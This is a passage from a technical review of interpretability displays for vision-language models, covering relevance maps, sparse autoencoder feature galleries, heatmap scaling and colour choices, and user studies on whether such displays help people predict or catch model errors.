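Angular relevance does better on every set, although the difference is modest on the first three. The comparison with attention is less clear. In the published examples, plain attention maps look worse than both other methods, but the score table includes attention only through Kang and colleagues' method, which uses a few selected heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and a separate model to clean up the outlines, angular relevance scored higher than that method on seven of eight test splits and lower on the eighth (66.4 against 68.1). The results are fairly close, so the claim that the new maps consistently outperform attention goes slightly too far.

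Finding the right object is also evidence only of plausibility. To test faithfulness, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the highest-scoring patches with an average patch. Accuracy at locating objects fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, while replacing equally many random patches lowered it to 87.6%. So the patches matter, but the test doesn't show that angular relevance finds them better than the logit lens, which wasn't tested. The result may also not apply to ordinary models, because the starting accuracy matches that of a version trained to align its patches with words, while the model without this training scored 90.05%.

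The model doesn't use the last layer's outputs at the image positions to write its answer, a problem that also affects the causal graphs in LVLM-Interpret. Angular relevance describes what remains at each patch after the model's processing. This may be a good clue to what the model used earlier, but it cannot be part of what caused the answer. The method also averages the directions of the content words in the query, which loses the relations between them, so "the dog left of the man" and "the man left of the dog" produce the same map.

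A hidden state can contain facts that don't correspond to any single word, so a failed read-out doesn't prove that information is missing. A probe, a small network trained to predict a property from hidden states, can detect some of these facts. But a probe may memorise its training examples, so Sheta and colleagues trained a second set of probes on randomly shuffled answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the real probes were almost perfect on many questions about simple scenes and clearly better than those trained on shuffled answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the difference was small. Logit-lens displays could use a similar control, for instance by showing how often the word "bus" appears on patches from pictures without a bus.

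### Feature galleries

A neuron is a single entry in one of the model's internal vectors. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the model on a large set of images and display those that activate it most strongly. These images might all show dogs, which would suggest that the neuron responds to dogs. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the images for one of these might show dogs, car wheels and handwriting.

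Sparse autoencoders try to separate these mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give the two steps as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $z$ contains the feature activations and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. The function $f$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the number or total size of active features. For a patch of the yellow shirt, the result might be 3.0 times a "yellow" direction plus 2.2 times a "cloth" direction, plus a few others. The network doesn't supply these names. People or other models add them after looking at examples.

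ConceptViz covers Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. Each of the model's 26 layers has a sparse autoencoder that splits each hidden state into 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. That is too many to inspect one by one, so ConceptViz lets users search for a concept, browse related features and check examples. GPT-4o-mini named each feature based on the examples that activated it most strongly.

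*Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the neurons of image models. SemanticLens collects the images that most activate each neuron, passes them through a model such as CLIP, and averages the resulting embeddings to give the neuron a position in CLIP's embedding space. A user can then type "dog" and find the neurons whose examples are closest to that word. However, a neuron's position depends entirely on its strongest examples and on how CLIP measures similarity, so the search will mix up two skin conditions if CLIP does not distinguish them.

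For vision-language models, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) released interactive explorers with *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and three related models. Most features were active mainly for images or mainly for text, but many of their directions had little to do with the difference between the two. A gallery that contains only photographs therefore doesn't show that a feature represents "being a photograph". When they retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points, the common features reappeared, but the rare and specific ones changed drastically. A gallery for a rare concept may therefore depend as much on the autoencoder's training run as on the model.

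### How galleries mislead

The examples that activate a feature most strongly are not typical of it. For example, a feature might be active on 20,000 image patches, with an average activation of 2, while a gallery displays only the top nine, with activations around 9.5. Those nine would represent about 0.2% of the feature's total activation. If they all showed yellow school buses, while the other patches showed lemons, raincoats and road markings, "yellow" would be a much better name for the feature than "school bus", which would be wrong almost every time the feature was active in ordinary use.

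In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented a related illusion in a text model. From each of several datasets, they collected the sentences that most activated the same neuron. The sentences from any one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, so a gallery of them would have looked convincing, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. They recommend testing a proposed concept on more than one dataset. Showing examples from several activation levels would address the school bus problem, and the data behind ConceptViz already includes such samples.

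Some displays show an artificial picture instead of real examples. The software starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that someone can manipulate a network so that these pictures show whatever that person chooses. They added a small circuit that distinguishes artificial pictures from natural images. The neuron responds to natural images as before, but the circuit feeds it a different signal for artificial ones, so the resulting picture is unrelated to what the neuron normally does.

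Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process the artificial pictures very differently from natural images. This weakens the case for using the pictures as explanations even when nobody has tampered with the model. Galleries of real images avoid this trick but are still open to the selection problems described above.

Galleries can even look meaningful for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on text models with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). In many settings, the features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained models. This makes sense because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, so an autoencoder can recover a "dog" feature just because the word "dog" was in the input. A random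 image model would probably also produce a feature for yellow patches.

Features from trained models may still be meaningful. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already compared a small trained model with a randomised one. Many features of the randomised model responded to a single word, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest, whereas the trained model had many features that responded to broader contexts. The automated test may give too much credit for features that are easy to explain. Both results suggest that anyone presenting a gallery as evidence of what a model has learned should first produce galleries from the same model with random weights and check that a person can tell the two sets apart.

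### Changing a feature

A gallery shows which inputs go with a feature, but not what the feature does to the answer. Researchers test that by ablating the feature (removing it) or steering the model with it (adding more of it). With the feature's activation $z_k$ and its direction $d_k$, the modified hidden state is

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - z_k d_k,\qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + a\,d_k$$

where $a$ is a strength that the user chooses. It is better to edit the original hidden state like this than to replace it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, since the reconstruction is never perfect and its errors could change the answer too.

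In the shirt example, a user would subtract 3.0 times the "yellow" direction from the shirt patches and ask about the colour again. If "yellow" loses much of its lead over the next most likely colour, the feature probably contributed to the original answer. As a control, the user should also remove other active features that change the vector's length by a similar amount, because any damage of that size might lower the lead somewhat. If subtracting the "yellow" direction has no effect, a second feature may carry the same information.

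Steering tests whether a feature is enough to produce an effect. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that changing features in CLIP's image encoder changes what LLaVA writes, without retraining. This is much stronger evidence than a gallery because it connects the feature to the model's output. ConceptViz includes steering for the same reason.

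Steering can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents. A large value of $a$ pushes the hidden state far outside its normal range, so $a$ should stay within the range of activations that real images produce. The direction may also make the word "yellow" more likely without representing the colour of anything. If steering makes LLaVA call a man's purple shirt yellow, the user should also ask what he is holding. If the answer is again "yellow", the feature is promoting the word rather than changing how the model represents the shirt.

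## How drawing and interaction change the picture

Attention weights, relevance scores and logit-lens probabilities are numbers that software turns into images. Depending on the settings, the same 576 scores can look like a sharp highlight on one object or a glow over half the photograph. Interaction gives users more choices, such as which attention head to open and where to set a slider, which makes it easier for them to produce the picture they expected.

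### Stretching each map to its own range

Many programs give the lowest score in a map the darkest colour and the highest score the brightest:

$$s'_i = \frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

Take two maps with three patches each. Every score in map B is 100 times larger than the matching score in map A.

| Patch | Score, map A | Score, map B | Brightness, each map stretched separately | Brightness of A, shared scale from 0 to 0.2 | Brightness of B, shared scale |
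|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0 in both | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Trousers | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.33 in both | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Shirt | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 in both | 0.01 | 1 |

The maps are identical when each is scaled separately. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) illustrates the problem with four drawings of one explanation and recommends using a single scale for a whole set of images. The top of the scale is the 99th percentile of all the scores in the set, so that a few extreme values don't determine it.

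A shared scale only makes sense if a score means the same thing in every image, which isn't always true of attention weights. If two models give the picture the same total attention, the average weight per image token is 2.25 times as high in a model with 256 image tokens as in one with 576. A shared scale also leaves map A almost black, so nobody can see where its peak is. Printing the highest score next to a stretched map would show the user both where the peak is and how high it is.

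Subtracting the minimum causes a different problem when scores can be negative. Scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 1, so a patch with no effect gets a quarter of the full brightness. On a scale from blue through white to red, white would fall at 0.1 and the patch with no effect would be pale blue, as if it had counted against the answer. Fixing white at zero avoids this.

### Outliers and percentile cuts

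A few very high scores can make the rest of a map invisible. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed integrated gradients for a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "fireboat". On a linear scale, the drawing showed the water jets on the left but not the jets on the right or the boat. It looked much like a drawing of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total score.

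To see why, they sorted the pixels by score and added the scores from the highest down until they reached 75% of the total. The highest score was about 25 times that of the last pixel added. If the highest-scoring pixel gets a brightness of 255, the last one gets about 10, which looks black. They then clipped the scores, replacing everything above the 99th percentile with the value at the 99th percentile. The ratio fell from 25 to 5, and the last pixel's brightness rose to about 50. However, clipping also makes the top 1% of pixels all look the same.

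Five ophthalmologists compared clipped and unclipped drawings of the same scores for 87 retinal photographs, with two doctors judging each photograph. For the clipped drawings, the software capped scores at the 95th percentile and set everything below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped drawings by about two to one. These missed important features more often than the clipped drawings but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. In a second comparison, with 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped drawings, also by about two to one, even though the outlines missed more.

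These preferences indicate which drawings the doctors found useful, but are weak evidence about which drawing represents the model best. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the photograph that has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to associate certain cameras with certain kinds of cases. A doctor could reasonably consider the notch irrelevant and prefer a drawing that doesn't highlight it, but a developer would need to see it.

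Cutting off low values can also mislead. A display that marks everything above the 90th percentile marks about 58 of LLaVA's 576 patches on every image, apart from ties, even if the model did not use the image at all. If the evidence is a small sign that covers six patches, at least 52 of the marked patches lie outside it. If the evidence covers 200 patches, at least 142 of them stay unmarked.

To improve how its maps look, *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets all scores below the 80th percentile to the same minimum value and all scores above the 99th to the same maximum value. On LLaVA's grid, this would give 461 patches the same dark colour and the top six the same bright one.

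The causal graph by Stan and colleagues also starts from a fixed number of image tokens, the 50 that receive the most attention from one head. If the head spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, those 50 tokens receive slightly more than 8.7% of the image's total. If it concentrates on the shirt, they might receive 90%. The user sees 50 yellow marks either way, so the display should print their share of the attention. A fixed threshold is often better than a fixed number of patches. For example, an occlusion map could mark only patches whose removal lowers the answer's margin by at least 1, and would mark none if no patch met that threshold.

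### Smoothing

When LVLM-Interpret enlarges a 24 by 24 relevance map to 336 by 336 pixels, bilinear interpolation has to fill 196 pixels for every score. Suppose one patch has a score of 1 and all its neighbours have 0. At a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from the patch's centre, each at most 14 pixels, the drawing shows

$$\left(1-\frac{|d_x|}{14}\right)\left(1-\frac{|d_y|}{14}\right)$$

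The result is a soft spot that fades out over 28 × 28 pixels, four times the area of the patch. At the corners of the patch, the value is only 0.25.

Contours look even more precise. If two neighbouring patches score 0.2 and 0.6, a contour at 0.5 runs 10.5 pixels from the first centre. Raising the second score to 0.8 moves the contour 3.5 pixels closer to that centre, even though the photograph hasn't changed.

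### Colour, and what people accept

Transparent overlays mix the colours of the heatmap with those of the photograph. If yellow stands for low scores, orange for medium and red for high, a half-transparent red over a yellow shirt looks orange, so the highest-scoring patches look like medium ones. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by drawing the scores over a grey version of the photograph. They also suggest letting the user switch to the original with a click. However, their example colours, green for positive and red for negative, are hard for many colour-blind people to tell apart.

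In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how much drawing style matters when the scores stay the same. They showed 90 people images with an outlined object and nine drawings of one Grad-CAM map, each with different settings, and had them select every drawing that captured the object well. One group saw heatmaps, another contour lines, and another masks that only separated high scores from low ones.

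People accepted more drawings as the map's overlap with the object increased, but the size of the increase depended on the drawing style. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, they accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps, 0.85 more of the contour drawings and 0.4 more of the masks. In one example with a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted three masks made from the same scores. The person who saw heatmaps seems to have ignored the dimmer areas around the bear, which a mask doesn't distinguish from the rest.

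Participants were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. A designer who chooses a cut-off by asking people which drawing looks right will therefore tend to choose one that lets the map cover too much. Participants judged whether a map matched the object, not whether it matched the model, so Zhao and colleagues measured plausibility.

Evidence on the choice of colours is less clear. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier was right. Each person saw three colour scales: blue-white-red, Coolwarm and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Accuracy averaged 51.4%, close to chance, while confidence averaged 73%.

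Labarta and colleagues report that the colour scale made no significant difference to performance. But their published tests compare the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment with the other 377 under each colour scale, and don't compare the scales directly. Colour also has little chance to affect accuracy if almost everyone is guessing.

Participants with an impairment reported less confidence and more effort than those without one under all three colour scales. The gap between the groups in how efficient they rated the task was smallest with blue-white-red (an effect size of 0.25, where 0 means no difference), larger with Cividis (0.52) and largest with Coolwarm (0.69). This suggests that a display can still be hard to use for people with an impairment even if its palette is designed to be accessible. However, it isn't strong evidence against Cividis, because the group included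 23 people with low vision or other impairments as well as 55 with colour blindness.

### Averages and missing parts of the image

Averaging over heads can hide the most informative one. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads puts a weight of 0.64 on a shirt patch and the others put nothing on it. The average is 0.02. An attention sink that gets 0.05 from every head averages 0.05 and looks two and a half times as bright. When Yu and Ananiadou ranked all of LLaVA's heads by their importance for colour questions, one head in layer 19 accounted for 19.4% of the total. In an average over all 1,024 heads, it counts for about 0.1%. LVLM-Interpret also averages over words when the user selects several, which can dilute the map for "yellow" in the same way.

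A heatmap can also be in the wrong place if the display shows a different image from the one the model received. For example, some software shrinks a photograph 672 pixels wide and 504 high to 448 by 336, then cuts 56 pixels off each side, so the model never receives the left and right eighths. If the display stretches the grid over the whole photograph, the leftmost patches appear 84 pixels too far to the left, and the map could highlight a person who was never in the model's input. Yu and Ananiadou's tool avoids this by showing the cropped image.

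Other software keeps the whole photograph and pads it to a square. For the same photograph on LLaVA's grid, the top three and bottom three rows, 144 patches in total, would contain only padding. Some models instead cut a large photograph into tiles and add a small version of the whole picture. A face then has one set of scores in a tile and another in the small version, and a display that draws only the tiles may be blank where the model relied on the small version.

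### Searching among heads

A user who expects to see attention on the shirt can keep opening heads until one shows it. To estimate how good the best match would be by luck, assume that smooth maps have about 20 independent regions, and that the heads are independent of one another and unrelated to the shirt. The correlation $r$ between a head's map and the shirt's outline then varies around zero. Fisher's transformation makes it roughly normal:

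$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard deviation of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{20-3}} = 0.243$$

The highest of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. This gives a $z$ of 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. A single head chosen in advance would match this well only about once in a thousand tries. A user who stopped after 20 heads would still find a best match of about 0.42 on average.

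Real heads don't meet these assumptions. Many have similar maps, so there are effectively fewer than 1,024, which lowers the best match expected by luck. But people tend to photograph things in the middle of the picture, and if many heads also favour the middle, they will match almost any object, even if they have nothing to do with it. The best match expected by luck also depends on the number of independent regions. With 100 instead of 20, it would be only about 0.32.

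Measuring the level of chance is therefore better than calculating it. The software can move the shirt's outline to many other places in the image, search all the heads again each time and record the best match. If the best match scores 0.70 for the real outline but typically 0.65 for the moved ones, the real match is only slightly better than chance.

Aflalo and colleagues ran a search of this kind in VL-InterpreT. For each head, they correlated the attention map for a word that refers to a person with that person's outline, which came from a separate segmentation model. They picked out a head in layer 8 with a particularly high correlation. The correlations averaged less than 0.1 in the early layers and more than 0.5 in the middle and later layers. Chance could produce a few heads with high correlations but would hardly raise the average of whole layers, so this trend is good evidence against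 pure luck.

The trend doesn't show that the maps depend on the word. Heads in later layers might highlight people for any word, since people are often the most prominent thing in a film scene. Correlating the maps for "plants" with the person's outline would test this. Finding out whether the model needs the selected head would require switching it off, as Park and colleagues did with theirs.

### False findings in visual exploration

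Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, ten tests of pure noise produce at least one false positive in about 40% of cases. The same test applied to 1,024 unrelated heads would flag about 51 of them.

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people make such mistakes when they explore data with charts. They used artificial datasets, so they knew which patterns were real. Participants explored the data freely and reported any observations they thought were reliable, and more than 60% of these were false.

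The figure probably doesn't carry over directly to attention heatmaps. The participants worked with charts of ordinary data, and Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Odds and Insights* that the experiment didn't penalise participants for false findings. When Battle and Heer gave people more specific questions, at most 25% of the answers were wrong, although this isn't the same measure as the share of false findings. Browsing attention heads without a clear question is closer to the first experiment.

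Sarma and colleagues added rewards for correct decisions and penalties for wrong ones. Their participants looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing sales data from 20 of a region's 200 stores, and decided which regions were profitable on average. People who saw only the individual data points did worse than a statistical test with no correction for the number of charts. People who also saw how uncertain each average was did better than that test, but worse than one with the standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Most heatmaps show no uncertainty, so their users are probably closer to the people who saw only the data points.

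### Editing the image as a test

Browsing gives the user different views of a single run, which can suggest that the colour in the model's answer came from the shirt. The user can test that guess by repainting the shirt purple in LVLM-Interpret's image editor and asking again. The model then computes a new answer from the edited image, and that answer can prove the guess wrong.

If the user doesn't write down the expected answer before running the edit, almost any result can seem to fit. "Purple" would confirm that the model looks at the shirt, while "yellow" might seem to confirm that it recognises the kind of shirt. Several edits are better than one, because a model that named one of ten colours at random would match the expected answer 10% of the time on a single edit, but only 0.1% of the time on three in a row.

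A control edit changes something that should not affect the answer. Stan and colleagues' example with the purple and green shirts has no such edit, and a model that named the most striking colour would have given the same answers. Repainting the trousers purple and asking about the shirt would test whether the model was identifying the shirt's colour or naming the most striking one. Painting over the shirt in its original yellow would be another useful control, because if the answer changed, the brush marks would be affecting it.

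Users can also keep editing an image until they get the result they want. If irrelevant edits change the answer 5% of the time, a user who tries ten of them has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, the answer may change without any edit, so the user should first run the original image several times.

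A successful edit shows that the answer depends on the shirt's colour, but not that the displayed head carried that information. Similarly, if the user asks about the trousers instead and the heatmap moves to them, this shows that the head responds to the question, but the model might still get its answer through other heads.

### Designing a better display

A display should use one scale for all maps a user is likely to compare. It should offer the stretched version as an option, with its highest score printed beside it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the prediction it explains, the model's score for that prediction, and whether the colours distinguish positive from negative contributions. For a vision-language model, the label should also give the answer word, the layer and the head.

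The software should show the patch grid by default and offer smoothing as an option for presentations. It should draw the grid on the image the model received, grey out any padding, and clearly mark the parts the model never received.

Users also need to see whether a pattern survives small changes in the settings. On LLaVA's grid, cuts at the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles mark about 86, 58 and 29 patches. If the map seems to show reliance on the shirt at only one of these cuts, that pattern probably comes from the cut. The same check works for neighbouring layers and for slightly different wordings of the question. Showing the versions side by side helps. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues found that judgements varied a lot when people saw one drawing at a time, and depended strongly on the order in which they saw them. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a slider for clipping, which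 is convenient but lets users adjust the map until it matches what they expected. The display should therefore record the setting they started with.

To check whether a map is specific to the current photograph, the software could mix it with 19 maps that the same head produced for other images and draw each one over the photograph. A colleague who hasn't seen the real map would then try to pick it out. A guess would be right 5% of the time. If the colleague can't do better than that over several images, the maps show little that is specific to each picture, however sensible they look.

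Finally, the software should save a history of every head the user opened, every setting, and every edit with its prediction. Zgraggen and colleagues found that an analysis that counts every comparison a person made, including those that produced no finding, can do about as well as checking the findings on new data. Most people could not remember all their comparisons after an hour of browsing. With a saved history, a colleague can also see how many heads the user opened before finding a convincing one.

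## What people conclude from the displays

A faithful, carefully drawn heatmap can still leave its reader with a false belief about the model. Researchers study what people conclude from displays, but they measure very different things. They might show participants a heatmap and ask them to rate it, report how sure they feel, predict what the model will answer about another photograph, judge whether its answer is right, or decide whether to act on that answer. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on another. For example, people can enjoy a display and feel confident after using it without getting better at catching the model's mistakes.

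### Liking and trust

Eidt and Feldhus had 18 computer science undergraduates spend about an hour with ELIA, their interface for a text model, and rate its pages from 1 to 5. An interactive 3D plot of prompts got a median of 5 for clarity, while a heatmap showing which input words influenced the output got 3 for ease of use, the lowest median in the study. In interviews, the students praised the views they could explore and called the heatmaps confusing.

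The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience 98% and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, p = 0.23) and suggest that ELIA's written explanations lowered the barrier for novices. The evidence for this is weak. Almost everyone answered almost everything correctly, which left little room for scores to vary with experience, and with 18 people a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. The study also reports no group that used the displays without the written explanations, and the students often asked the person running the session for help.

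People seem willing to accept lower accuracy in exchange for explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between an image classifier that explained its predictions and a more accurate one that didn't. On average, they wanted the second classifier to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would give up the explanations, and they wanted a larger difference when the stakes were higher. The same study gives little reason to think that the explanations helped people catch enough errors to make up for the lower accuracy.

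Higher trust isn't a benefit in itself. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes a workshop where people solved visual tasks with a blindfolded partner and an AI model, calls trust appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little miss useful help. If a display raises the average trust rating from 4 to 5, we can't tell whether that is an improvement without knowing how often the model is right.

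### Confidence and agreement

Liang and colleagues tested the feature galleries in MultiViz by asking 15 people, five per condition, to name the concept behind each of 20 features in LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. There were no correct names to check the answers against, so the researchers measured confidence and agreement. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

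| What people saw | Confidence (1 to 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of one input activate the feature | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus other inputs that strongly activate it | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| The same, with highlights on the other inputs | 4.50 | 0.69 |

About 70% of the total rise in confidence, from 1.74 to 4.50, came from adding the other inputs without any highlights, and the heatmaps on those inputs added comparatively little. Liang and colleagues rightly point out that MultiViz also chooses the inputs, but a developer who only wants to name features could get most of the benefit from a simple gallery.

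The larger problem is that people can agree on a wrong name for a feature, as they probably would with the gallery of yellow school buses. Agreement shows only that the display leads people to the same interpretation. The researchers could have tested whether that interpretation was right by asking people to predict which new images would activate the feature.

In the experiment on colour scales by Labarta and colleagues, people felt fairly confident even though their accuracy was close to chance.

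### Predicting the model's answers

In a simulation test, people predict the model's output, and researchers compare the prediction with the actual output. The test is harder to fake than a rating because it has a correct answer.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, ran such a test on a model that answered questions about images by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 crowd workers saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some workers had to predict the model's exact answer, and others only whether it would be right. For the first 50 images, some workers learned after each guess what the model had done, and the other 50 images were used to test them.

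| | Naming the exact answer | Predicting whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 31.4% (the model's most common answer to that question) | 58.3% (always "right") |
| Workers without feedback | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Workers with feedback on 50 images | 51.1% | 75.8% |

The workers quickly learned the model's tendencies. For example, it gave answers like "daytime" when asked for the time, and it was bad at counting.

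Explanations made no significant difference to workers' performance on either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried attention heatmaps, Grad-CAM maps, and bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers. They showed workers these explanations with feedback, without feedback, and during training only. Because the workers were spread over many conditions, the study could have failed to detect a small benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the benefit from feedback.

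The heatmaps did contain some information about errors. Small networks trained to predict the model's failures were right 65% of the time when given the question and the image, and 73% of the time when given the question and the Grad-CAM map. The networks learned from many thousands of examples, while the workers saw 50. The useful patterns in the maps may have been too faint for anyone to learn in ten or twenty minutes.

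MultiViz produced a much more favourable result. Liang and colleagues gave people increasingly complete versions of the display and asked them to predict the outputs of three models on 20 examples each. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the standard deviation across the three people in each condition.

| What people saw | LXMERT (questions about images, VQA 2.0) | LRTF (film genres) | MulT (sentiment in video) |
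|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the parts of each modality | 55.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 13.2 | 71.7 ± 17.6 |
| Plus interactions between modalities | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 53.7 ± 7.6 | 76.7 ± 10.4 |
| Plus what activates the top features in this example | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 56.7 ± 7.6 | 78.3 ± 2.9 |
| Plus other examples that activate those features | 71.7 ± 15.3 | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Plus the weight of each feature (full MultiViz) | 81.7 ± 2.9 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

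The rise from 55.0% to 81.7% on VQA 2.0 is large, but it comes from comparing two groups of three people. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the three who saw one part of the display each got 11 of 20 right, while the three who saw the full display got 16, 16 and 17. The scores with four parts must have been 11, 15 and 17, so one person did no better than those who saw only one part. With three people per group, a test based on ranks can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, even if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. Liang and colleagues repeated the full condition with 100 examples and got 80%. That makes it unlikely that they had chosen 20 easy examples, but it doesn't help much with the small number of people.

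Even the weakest condition included some explanation, since participants saw which words and image regions mattered. The study therefore measures what the later parts of the display add to the earlier ones. It doesn't show how well people would do with only the image and the question. They might do quite well, since a good model usually gives the answer a person would expect.

The display may also have revealed some of the answers. MultiViz computes the explanation for a particular output, and people then try to guess that output from the explanation. If the other examples for a feature are all questions about blue things, "blue" becomes an obvious guess. Everyone scored 100% on sentiment once they saw such examples, which is consistent with this. A correct guess made this way wouldn't show that the person could predict the model's answer to a new question.

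Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Their 1,150 participants studied images together with an image classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its output for new images without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped on two of three tasks. In one, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, and the heatmaps made this visible. In the other, it distinguished kinds of leaves, and most people wouldn't have known which parts of a leaf to look at. No heatmap method helped on the third task, which was to predict when a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

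This pattern makes sense. A heatmap can show that a classifier focuses on the snow rather than the dog, and people can apply this to new pictures. But if a classifier focuses on the right animal and still confuses two species, the heatmap highlights the animal whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues similarly found that vision-language models' attention often landed on the evidence even when the answer was wrong.

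### Spotting errors

A study of error detection needs cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, and should report results for the two separately. If a model is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts every output scores 70% but catches no errors.

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a model would answer questions about images correctly. Participants were split into six groups of 15. Five groups each saw a different display: an attention heatmap, a heatmap they could redraw, a heatmap over whole objects, a combination of labelled boxes, relations and text, or all of these together. The sixth group saw no display. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers. The study collected 10,513 predictions.

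People who saw explanations were better overall at predicting whether the model would answer correctly than those who didn't. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Explanations may have made people more suspicious of the model, which would improve their predictions when it was wrong and worsen them when it was right. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because overall accuracy also improved. The p-values are likely too small, because a standard chi-squared test assumes that every prediction is independent, and only 90 people made all of these predictions. Some of the displays also included labels and descriptions that people had written for the images. These could have helped participants judge how hard a question was without telling them anything about the model.

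Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Those who gave high ratings predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if people called an explanation "helpful" when it convinced them that the model would get the answer right. Alipour and colleagues present the correlation as a sign that the explanations were effective, but it looks more like a reason to be cautious about using ratings to evaluate explanations.

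The group most relevant to interactive displays could redraw the heatmap. When a participant drew a new map, the software multiplied it into the image features and the model answered again. These participants were more confident in their predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that the drawings could change how the model used the image but not how it used the question, and that several rounds of redrawing might work better. They also interpret the higher confidence as evidence that interaction helped people understand the model better, which is hard to reconcile with the lower accuracy. People who saw all the displays at once didn't do better than the rest either, and some said in interviews that the amount of information or the contradictions between displays had confused them.

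The models in both studies date from 2016 and 2017 and could only pick an answer from a fixed list, so the results may not carry over to a model that writes its own sentences. Evidence from a few years later, on image classifiers, is not much more encouraging. *HIVE* tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation, and they found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate answers and picked the correct answer about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations contained some useful information, but people who saw only one were usually convinced by it even when the prediction was wrong.

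Recent work on vision-language models has produced better results on narrower tasks. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about scanned documents. It draws a heatmap of relevant text, puts a box around the answer, then reads the answer from the box alone. Seventeen people evaluated 204 examples and recognised 88% of the correct answers and 91% of the wrong ones as such.

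Using only the explanation, participants answered the question correctly in 88% of the cases where the model was right and 15% of those where it was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement that the box helped them verify answers at 6, and the statement that they would double-check even when the evidence looked strong at 5.76.

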